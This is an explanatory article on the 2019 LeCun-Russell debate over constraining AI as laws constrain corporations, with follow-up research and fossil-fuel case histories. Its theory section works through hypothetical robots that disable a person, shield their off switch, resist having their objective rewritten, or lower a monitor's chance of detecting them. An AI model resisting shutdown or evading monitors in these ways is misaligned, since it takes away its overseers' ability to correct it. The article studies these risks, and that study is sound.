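# LeCun and Russell on whether AI can be constrained as laws constrain corporations (2019)

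## What LeCun and Russell said

In the autumn of 2019, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell debated in a public Facebook thread whether people can constrain artificial intelligence (AI) the way societies constrain corporations, through laws, fines and other changes to their incentives. LeCun thought they could, and expected machines to be easier to constrain because engineers can rewrite their goals directly. Russell answered that a corporation is already a kind of profit-maximizing machine, and that fossil-fuel companies had continued to maximize profit despite the harm to humanity.

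LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. He had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and was about to publish *Human Compatible*, a book on how people might keep control of machines more capable than they are.

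### How the thread began

On 26 September 2019 LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but does not supply them. Natural selection gave animals the drive to survive and to compete for rank. AI systems did not evolve that way, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to want to take over the world. They worried more about AI weapons, lost jobs and widening inequality.

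The comparison with corporations came up only in the comments, which Ben Pace copied, with typos corrected, to the online forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). A commenter named Elliot Olds opened by objecting that power and survival help with almost any goal, so a capable machine would seek them without any instinct for domination. Researchers call these instrumental goals, meaning that an agent pursues them only because they help it reach something else. Russell supported Olds with a toy example of a robot that disables a person to fetch coffee.

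LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it, and "rather incompetent" to leave no way to add safeguards later. He said that education and laws provide such safeguards for humans, which led to the argument about corporations.

### Objectives and penalties

An objective function is the quantity that a system's builders design or train it to maximize or minimize. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the common varieties. A problem-solving program gets a cost function and looks for the lowest-cost way to reach its goal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time.

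A penalty term is a part that the builders add to the objective to make unwanted behaviour score worse. For a system that minimizes cost, the new objective is

J = C + λH,

where C is the cost of the task, H measures the unwanted behaviour and λ is the weight the builders give it. Suppose a delivery company's software picks the route with the fewest minutes. The fast route takes 30 minutes and runs past a school, and the other takes 36. The software picks the school route. If the company adds a penalty of 10 minutes for passing the school, that route scores 40 and the software switches. With a penalty of only 4 minutes it scores 34, and the vans keep driving past the school. Engineers speak of a guardrail when they mean such a penalty, or a flat prohibition, to hold whatever task the system is given.

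Before the company added the penalty, the danger to the children was what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on others and is missing from the decision-maker's objective. Misalignment is the broader term for a gap between what an agent pursues and what the people affected by it want.

LeCun had been describing law in these terms for some weeks. In August 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he called the legal code "the design of an objective function", since it lists what people may not do and the penalties for doing it. He also said that a powerful machine with an unconstrained objective would do damaging things to achieve it, and cited HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of misalignment. LeCun and Russell therefore agreed that an unconstrained objective is dangerous, but disagreed about how hard it is to add the missing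 constraints, and to add them in time.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun made the case over several comments. Put together as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Education and laws shape what people pursue. Evolution hardwired some drives, and laws add penalties on top, so that people acquire instrumental goals such as "don't steal" in order to avoid punishment.
2. Laws also correct "super-human" entities, namely corporations and governments, and societies have been designing objectives for these for millennia.
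3. Machines will be much easier to correct than people or organizations, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.
4. Existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such."

LeCun concluded that the risk of building such a threat by accident is not high. He expected mistakes, and compared them to early jetliners losing their wings and early cars lacking seat belts. He thought society needs a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems surface.

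LeCun's claim about machines rests on a distinction between intrinsic objectives, which an agent itself pursues, and extrinsic ones, which are rewards and punishments that others impose. A fine is extrinsic because it makes pollution expensive for a company without changing the company's interest in profit. LeCun argued that people can shape a machine's intrinsic objective directly. He also wanted part of that objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. If he is right that people can do this, the comparison with law understates how much control they will have, and a patchy record of laws on corporations would be weaker evidence against him.

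LeCun conceded that correcting corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and he called this a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. This seems to conflict with his claim, one comment later, that existential threats have to be explicitly designed. He may have been thinking of governments that build nuclear weapons, which are explicitly designed threats, but he did not say so. If he meant corporations whose pursuit of profit gets out of control, he had already granted much of what Russell went on to argue.

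### Russell's answer

Russell had brought corporations into the thread before LeCun made the argument from law. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, had asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers build machines to optimize a fixed objective that they assume they know completely. His examples were social media software that maximizes clicks, photo-labelling software that minimizes its total number of errors and, "per Danny Hillis", fossil-fuel companies that maximize profit.

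Hillis, an inventor and computer scientist, had for some years compared organizations to thinking machines. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, he described governments and corporations as "semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve them. Three weeks before the thread, Hillis (2019) went further in *Emergences*, calling corporations and nation states superintelligences that already exist. He said they do not quite serve their founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and that none of these groups controls them. He also said they can track the details of bills in Congress in ways no individual can, which lets them influence the government that is supposed to regulate them.

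Hillis spoke of emergent goals, which arise from the workings of the organization and which nobody wrote down, while Russell spoke of a fixed objective, profit, that people gave the corporation. The difference matters for LeCun's argument because a legislature could at least try to rewrite a fixed objective, but an emergent goal has no text to amend. The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised an objection to Hillis that applies to both versions. She pointed out that people became healthier and safer on average during the period when industrial corporations and nation states arose, and she saw no principle by which their goals must diverge from human ones. Hillis replied that this depends on the balance of power, which technology may be tipping towards the corporations.

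Late in the thread Russell turned to climate change and addressed LeCun by name. His argument has these steps.

1. People created the corporation, and it is "a fixed-objective maximizer".
2. Nobody created it in order to put humanity at risk.
3. Fossil-fuel corporations became extremely powerful and, in certain relevant senses, superintelligent. They foresaw global warming five decades ago, planned for it and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else.
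4. They lost the academic argument but won in the real world, "and the human race lost."

Russell said "many argue" that climate change is an existential or near-existential threat, and asked whether anyone had "explicitly designed" it as one. His question offers a counterexample to LeCun's fourth premise, but only for readers who accept that climate change is such a threat, a claim Russell did not defend himself. Someone who thinks warming will be very harmful but survivable can keep LeCun's premise as he worded it, but would still have to explain why a harm of this size grew for decades without correction.

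The climate comment bears only by implication on LeCun's second premise, that laws correct corporations. Russell came closest to discussing law in the comment just before it, on externalities. He wrote that pollution of the atmosphere is fairly easy to measure, so governments can charge for it through taxes or fines, and correction is possible "unless the offender is too powerful". He thought the damage from software that manipulates what people want and believe was very hard to price. On this account, law works as LeCun described only if someone can measure the harm and the offender is not strong enough to block the charge. Together, the two comments present fossil fuels as meeting the first condition but not the second. LeCun did not discuss climate change in his remaining comments in the transcript.

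Russell did not deny that engineers can edit a machine's objective, but he asked, in effect, who gets to edit it. LeCun had pointed out that Facebook changed what its feed maximized. Russell replied that the feed still runs inside a corporation that maximizes profit, and so "we cannot switch it off." The company, not the people the software affects, has the power to rewrite it.

Russell had already made this argument in December 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*. He described corporations as "effectively algorithmic machines" that use people as components and optimize quarterly profit, and he blamed them for most of the failure to tackle climate change. In a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked readers to think of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective and added that "it has won". By February 2026 he was applying similar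 reasoning to AI companies. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that each of their chief executives wants to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone, and its investors would remove the executive.

### Bengio's mediation

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, moderated the discussion and took a position between LeCun's and Russell's. He thought the dispute depended on whether people can handle misalignment, and he considered it reasonable to think they will, though not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not be, given the stakes.

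Bengio also stated a problem with the argument from law more plainly than Russell did. He said there may always be a gap between the objective people write down and what they actually want, and that a powerful AI could exploit it, just as very powerful corporations "often act legally but immorally". In his introduction to *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 interview with Russell for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin summarized *Human Compatible* as likewise predicting that superintelligent AI systems would probably find loopholes in laws against antisocial behavior.

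Bengio proposed financial penalties for companies whenever they hurt the common good, even if they break no explicit law. He also wanted to keep any person, company or AI system from gaining too much power. He agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over machines than over other humans, but thought some future system might be able to foil people's attempts to set its objective.

LeCun answered that, in that case, people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces outputs such as images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who knew this technique well, was not reassured. He wrote that discriminators tend to be biased, and that if the discriminator stops learning while the other network keeps optimizing against it, the other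 network ends up producing one narrow kind of output. He concluded that much research remained to be done.

In the last comment in the transcript, Bengio wrote that a bad law or a badly chosen objective did limited and local damage as long as the agents were individual humans. As agents become smarter and more powerful, he argued, they can cheat more easily and each error does more damage, possibly enough to threaten the whole of society. People would then have little warning or time to react. This weakens LeCun's case for relying on quick correction, which assumes that people can see a problem and survive it long enough to fix it.

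### Where LeCun saw agreement

LeCun also thought the discussion premature. Until someone has at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." Russell called this a very weak argument. He said the worry applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, and that we can see a more successful one would cause trouble without knowing how it would work. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without further reference to the objective.

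In his final comment, LeCun listed what he and Russell might agree on. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objective functions must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. He also said there should be an easy way to train the minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children, without reprogramming. Russell's own proposal, that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, is also based on the idea that nobody can write a complete objective in advance.

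LeCun suggested that the remaining disagreement was over the risk of inadvertently producing systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives that are badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". The word "somehow" suggests he found such a system hard to imagine. Russell's example of fossil-fuel companies suggests one way it could come about. A legislature faces no technical barrier to changing such a company's incentives, but on Russell's account the companies had enough power to prevent it.

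## Theory: what a penalty in an objective can and cannot do

LeCun said the behaviour Russell feared was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". Two small calculations, one about a robot and one about a firm, help show when that is true.

### The coffee robot

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Russell described a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent picks actions and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

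Russell gave no numbers, so suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that the person switches the robot off with probability 0.1. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it presses the button that disables the person, it always gets the coffee and scores 1. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore press the button, even without a built-in survival instinct.

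LeCun's penalty on disabling the person makes that choice worse than leaving the person alone, as long as the penalty is above 0.1. LeCun also wrote that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. The example partly supports him, since the robot had only 0.1 to gain, but a maximizer acts on any gain, however small.

Suppose next that the robot can shield its off switch, which lowers its score by 0.01, and that the designers did not think of this. The robot scores 0.99 if it uses the shield.

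| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 on disabling the person | Penalty of 0.2 on disabling and on shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disables the person | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shields the switch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

If the objective penalizes only disabling the person, the robot shields its off switch. A larger penalty would not help, because it would not apply to shielding the switch.

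Zador himself had brought up the shield as reassurance. He argued that attacking people would be a poor plan for most robots because people would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is "also one of the things we are trying to avoid."

The designers can also penalize the shield, and any penalty above 0.09 would be enough. It would be better to penalize any loss of people's ability to switch the robot off, which covers many cases at once. Even then, the robot might leave the switch alone but mislead the person about whether to use it.

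LeCun's result therefore holds only if the designers have penalized every easy way of staying on. Russell's holds only if the robot can foresee being switched off, has an easy and unpenalized way to prevent it, and acts only to maximize its score. If Zador is right that an attack would bring damaging retaliation, the robot will leave the person alone even without a penalty in its objective. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but not of an open-ended task such as Olds's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

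Alex Turner, who had spent that summer trying to prove theorems about this question, later criticized the whole debate as confused. He thought the participants should have specified the environment and a set of beliefs about which objective the machine might have, then asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or the one the machine learns. Russell had shown only that disabling the person is optimal in one toy world. Zador did make a claim about probability, that killing all humans is optimal in almost none of the possible scenarios, but he offered no calculation. In the example, Turner's question is how often a real machine would have some unpenalized way of staying on that reduces its objective by less than 0.1. More capable machines will find more such ways and more careful designers will leave fewer of them, but the example doesn't show which effect is larger.

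### A fine on a firm

The economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose a firm would gain 100 from a violation, the fine is 400 and the chance of punishment is 0.3. The expected fine is 120, so the firm is better off complying.

If the firm spends 10 on lobbying that halves the chance of punishment, perhaps by getting the inspectors' budget cut, the expected fine falls to 60. The violation then costs 70, including the lobbying, and gains 100, so the firm commits it and comes out 30 ahead.

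The government could raise the fine, but the firm would comply again only if the fine exceeded 600. A higher fine also makes lobbying more valuable, because halving the chance of punishment saves a violator 60 when the fine is 400 and 90 when it is 600. A fine also deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay.

The firm complies in the first case because it cannot influence enforcement. In the second case it can do so cheaply, so it breaks the law. If the lobbying cost more than 40, the firm would comply. Oil companies and many others do lobby over the rules that bind them, but the cost and effect of lobbying in this example are invented. Both cases assume that a law covers the harm. If no law does, the expected fine is zero and the firm goes ahead, as the robot did with the shield.

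### How far the analogy holds

The firm pays its fine only if somebody catches it, but the robot's penalty is part of what the robot maximizes, so it lowers the robot's score whether or not anyone is watching. If legislators could write a cost of 120 into what a firm itself pursues, they would need no inspectors, and the firm would gain nothing by lobbying to weaken them. LeCun claimed that machines have this advantage over law, and they do as long as they cannot affect their own objectives.

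Omitted cases are a problem for LeCun in both examples, because someone editing the objective who has not thought of the shield is no better off than a legislator who has not thought of a new pollutant. LeCun would edit the objective again when the problem appears. But a robot whose objective counts only coffee loses as much when an engineer rewrites that objective to fetch tea as when someone switches it off. If it can foresee the rewrite, it has the same reason to prevent it. The penalty enforces itself because the machine pursues whatever its objective contains, and this also gives the machine a reason to keep that objective as it is.

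Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human agents arrive with interests of their own and need incentives to serve anyone else, whereas an AI agent shares its designer's goal in principle, because the designer sets it. Once training has begun with a particular reward function, though, any difference between that function and what the designer really wants creates a conflict of interest. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it merely does well by its own reward at people's expense, and "strongly strategic" if it can manipulate people or rewrite its reward function. A robot that expects someone to rewrite its reward function might, for instance, withhold information from that person, much as a corporation might lobby legislators.

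### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied omitted cases in contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People cannot write one because they do not foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, LeCun was wrong to treat missing safeguards as a sign of stupidity, since competent designers will leave some out too.

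Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function has no term for vases. A human worker whose contract also omits vases will walk around it, because she expects that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, or because she would feel ashamed. Courts and custom supply the unwritten terms. LeCun's comparison with law leaves this out. A statute can be short because people already understand most of what it omits, but a machine given a penalty term may have no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action.

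The same literature partly supports LeCun. Economists recognize that it can be sensible to sign an incomplete contract and renegotiate once the parties know more, much as LeCun wanted objectives that people can update. But the other party has to agree to the new terms and can demand payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI in this way, so they should choose the first reward function with later changes in mind.

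They also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers will neglect whatever the tests do not measure, and a fixed salary may work better. Designers might likewise do well to weaken the main reward instead of adding penalties. Courtesy to other drivers is hard to score, but a self-driving car that is rewarded less for speed has less reason to cut them off.

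### Agents more capable than their principals

Economists study how a principal, the person who delegates a task, can get good work from agents who have different interests and cannot be fully monitored. The economist Robin Hanson argued in his Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of an AI catastrophe do not fit the findings of this research on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that human agents do betray their principals to the utmost when they can get away with it. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain powerful AI agents, and Armstrong did not think we could count on them. In the firm's calculation, this is the case where the chance of punishment falls to zero.

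*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) concluded that the literature provides little evidence either way. An extensive search and conversations with contract theorists turned up only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such a model of the coffee robot would assume that the designers know about the shield. These models "assume, rather than show" that this source of danger is absent. The post uses LeCun's remark about simple terms as an example, and says that agency models could not show whether he had covered every case.

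One commenter replied that real agency relations often involve actions the principal never thought of, so economists would have had good reason to add such actions to their models if leaving them out mattered much. Another thought the assumption of enforceable contracts was less of a problem than it looks, because a machine's "contract" is its own motivation, which is self-enforcing and which the machine has reason to preserve.

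Some researchers expect more from principal-agent theory. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists had already defined several of the behaviours that AI researchers have recently named. Shared definitions may help people design better monitoring, but they do not show that the monitoring would still work on an agent much more capable than its principal.

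### LeCun's guardrails

Since 2022 LeCun has developed his remedy under the name objective-driven AI. The machine has a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. People can specify a target, and the machine searches for a sequence of actions that its model predicts will reach it (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Guardrails are further terms in the objective that every plan has to satisfy.

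LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which developers fine-tune after the main training to give better answers. In his slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). At Brown University in April 2026, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

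A world model would let the coffee robot foresee that a shield would stop the person from switching the robot off, but the robot would not count this as bad unless the guardrails covered it. Russell made the general point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). A machine may well know that its plan causes problems for people, but if the designers left those problems out of its goal, they are "none of its concern". LeCun makes a similar argument against language models, saying that fine-tuning covers the common questions but leaves a long tail of others on which the system fails. Guardrails may also leave a long tail of cases uncovered.

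In the 2019 thread, LeCun asked why anyone would build a car without brakes. Another commenter, Richard Mallah, said AI systems might lack them because there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and because companies have strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

LeCun has not changed his mind since 2019, but his recent replies rest on different grounds. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. A sandbox restrains a machine from outside, as law restrains a firm, without changing the machine's objective. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, and that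 developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

### Machines that police machines

LeCun claimed that if the guardrails failed, a second machine built only to neutralize the dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not over people.

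Bengio cited actor-critic learning, as well as discriminators, to explain his doubts about letting one AI set another's objectives. In actor-critic learning, one part of a system acts and another, the critic, estimates how well things are going. Critics are biased too, so researchers use them only as a baseline that makes learning less noisy, not as the objective. Bengio also read Russell as worrying that defensive robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

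A police machine also lacks the main advantage of an edited objective, because it has to catch the offender. Suppose it detects the coffee robot's shield with probability 0.3 and imposes a penalty of 0.5. Shielding then scores 1 − 0.01 − 0.15 = 0.84, and the robot leaves its switch alone. But if the robot can halve the chance of detection by giving up another 0.01, shielding scores 0.905 and is again the better choice, as the offence was for the firm that lobbied. LeCun's claim that the specialist always wins means that no robot could reduce its chance of detection so easily, and he gave no argument for that beyond the general rule.

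His idea still has serious support. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) count using trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones among the most promising safety proposals, because without such help people will not be able to judge what very capable systems are doing.

### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell would drop the fixed objective altogether. In what he calls an assistance game, a person knows what they want, and a robot must satisfy those wants without knowing what they are. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and updates it by observing what the person says and does. Russell lists a result from this work that applies directly to the coffee robot: a machine uncertain about people's preferences never has a reason to stop them switching it off, and usually has some reason to let them.

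Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. If it shields its switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch within reach, and the person stops only the bad plan, the expected value is 0.8. The robot would therefore expect a worse result from shielding the switch even if shielding carried no penalty. Here the robot can infer from being switched off that its plan was bad, whereas in the earlier example being switched off only kept it from getting the coffee.

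The result depends on the person being a good judge. If people wrongly stopped good plans more than half the time, the robot in this example would do better with the shield. The result also depends on the robot remaining uncertain, because a robot that has become sure its plan is good is in the same position as the robot in the first example. Russell says a related result, that such robots do people no harm on balance, holds only under certain assumptions about the probabilities the robot starts with. A robot that gives some human preference a probability of zero will never learn of it, however much evidence it sees, so the problem of omitted cases can recur.

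Uncertainty does help with omissions that nobody has ruled out. Such a robot generally avoids changing things whose value it does not know, so it would tend to go around the vase. Bengio said in the thread that he liked this approach.

Russell lists other open problems. People do not always act on their preferences, and a machine that assumed they did might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine might lead people to want what is easy to provide. And somebody would have to ensure that companies deploy only machines of this kind. Russell thinks economic incentives would favour strict standards early on, but he is less hopeful about enforcement and compares the problem to malware. His remedy therefore needs effective regulation of powerful organizations, which he says failed with fossil fuels.

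### Machines that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They start from the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1897, who cares about the law only because of its consequences for him. On one common reading, he reasons like the firm in Becker's calculation. An AI agent loyal only to its user would reason the same way on the user's behalf, and would break the law whenever the expected costs were lower than the benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that treat a law as an obligation, whatever the chance of getting caught. They argue that because people design these agents, we need not rely on incentives alone.

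They point out that corporate law already works partly this way. In the United States, states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law breach their duty of good faith. This complicates both sides of the 2019 argument. LeCun treated law as purely extrinsic, but some of it shapes what a corporation is. Russell called the corporation a fixed-objective maximizer, although its directors have a legal duty that they may not set aside for profit. How much these duties change what companies do is a separate empirical question.

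Law-following AI would also help with the gaps in contracts. Earlier proposals for machines that obey laws relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. Current systems can read statutes and cases with some reliability, so they could apply broad standards to situations that no programmer foresaw.

The main objection is that current training methods give no strong assurance that an AI system will keep to any constraint, so O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents may not follow the law by default. Existing laws are also a problem because they were written with humans in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale, and that large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Legislators could pass new laws, but *Superintelligence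 and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. And a company whose AI agents refuse to break a law can still lobby to change it.

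## Case histories: how well laws have constrained corporations

Historians and economists have examined the claims behind Russell's fossil-fuel example. They have found strong evidence that the companies foresaw global warming and campaigned against action on it, but more mixed evidence that the campaign explains the world's failure to act.

### What the oil companies knew

Russell said the companies foresaw global warming around 1969. Benjamin Franta, a historian who has searched industry and university archives, found earlier warnings. His *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018) describes a 1959 symposium in New York where the physicist Edward Teller told oil executives that carbon dioxide from their fuel could melt the ice caps and flood coastal cities. In 1965 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, told its members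 about a similar warning from President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers.

In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of Exxon's temperature forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by Exxon scientists, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run. The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019, both per decade and per unit of extra heating from greenhouse gases. They included the second measure so that a projection would not fail merely because it assumed the wrong emissions. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

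By these tests, 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, in line with academic and government projections of the period. Projections with wide error bars pass the test more easily, but the researchers also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for a forecast of no warming. The company's models averaged 67 to 75%.

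Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil-fuel shares. Supran and colleagues also received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Critics can still check the result because the documents and temperature records are public.

The companies also planned for warming in at least some projects. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2015 that Shell had redesigned a North Sea gas platform in 1989, raising its height to allow for rising seas.

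Russell was therefore right about the companies' foresight, and the date he gave for it was, if anything, too late. But the same evidence counts against calling the companies superintelligent, because Exxon's scientists knew about as much as government and university scientists did, and published some of their results in journals. Governments could have acted on what their own advisers told them.

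### How far the companies caused the delay

Supran and colleagues found that Exxon's public statements contradicted its own science. The company exaggerated uncertainties, disparaged climate models and feigned ignorance about when human-caused warming would become detectable. Exxon, Shell and BP also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against emission limits from 1989 to 2002.

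The oil industry also argued that climate policies would cost too much. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2022) describes how oil companies and their associations paid consultants from the 1990s to the 2010s to estimate the cost of proposed policies. The consultants' models inflated the costs and ignored the benefits, and the results were often presented to the public as independent research.

The effect of this lobbying is harder to establish. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure it for the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse-gas emissions. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but not the Senate. Meng and Rode used share prices to estimate what each firm stood to gain or lose from the bill, and related this to the firm's spending on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying by all sides together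 reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a large effect for one campaign, but by the same estimate the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying.

Voters have rejected carbon prices both with and without heavy spending by the oil industry. In Washington State, 59% voted against a carbon tax in 2016, when oil companies spent little on the campaign. Two years later, oil companies spent about $31 million opposing a carbon fee, and about 57% voted against it. The two proposals differed, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the money decided the result. In France, protests forced the government to abandon a fuel tax rise in 2018.

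Private companies also produced less than half of the fuel. In the 2024 edition of the Carbon Majors database, which traces emissions since 1854 to 122 large producers, investor-owned companies accounted for 31% of those producers' emissions. The rest came from state-owned companies and states themselves, including the coal industries of China and the Soviet Union. Most of the emissions occur when customers burn the fuel.

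Europe is the clearest evidence that the companies could lose. Many of the same firms operate there, and the European Union has made power stations and heavy industry pay for their carbon dioxide since 2005. By 2024, emissions covered by its trading system had fallen to about half their 2005 level. Russell's statement that the human race lost describes US federal policy much better than European policy. The companies helped delay action, above all in the United States, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the delay was.

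ExxonMobil rejects this account. In response to the 2023 study, it said that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It has also cited a 2019 judgment in which a New York court cleared it of misleading investors. That case concerned how the company accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, so the judgment does not settle what Exxon told the public about the science.

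### The law on fossil-fuel companies in late 2026

The US Congress has never passed an economy-wide cap or tax on carbon dioxide. Federal limits have depended on the Clean Air Act and on a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency withdrew that finding in February 2026. About 20 states and many cities and environmental groups are challenging the withdrawal in a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August, according to Menton's (2026) blog post *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. Menton supports the withdrawal and accuses the challengers of stalling.

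On 14 September the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants and proposed repealing the rest. EPA (2026) argues that the 2024 rules relied on technology that is not available at the necessary scale and pace, and estimates savings of up to $310 billion.

Nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies for climate damage since 2017, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Several states have also proposed or passed "climate superfund" laws, which would charge the largest fossil-fuel emitters for the cost of adapting to a warmer climate.

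The most important of the lawsuits began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor. Eight years later, it has not gone to trial. Colorado's highest court let it proceed in May 2025. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026 and has not yet ruled. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the outcome.

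The companies argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act both bar states from applying their own law to harm from global emissions, and the Trump administration supports them. ExxonMobil told Fortune (2026) that "climate policy shouldn't be set through fragmented state‑court actions." Boulder's lawyer answered that the case is about deception, not emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, found several justices sceptical of the constitutional argument, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" against Boulder. The Court may also decide that it is too early to hear the case. The docket in Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* shows that Samuel Alito withdrew a week before the hearing, leaving eight justices.

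The companies rely on the Clean Air Act to block the states, while the EPA says the same act gives it no authority to limit greenhouse gases. If both positions prevail, neither the EPA nor a state court will be able to penalize these emissions, and the expected penalty will be close to zero.

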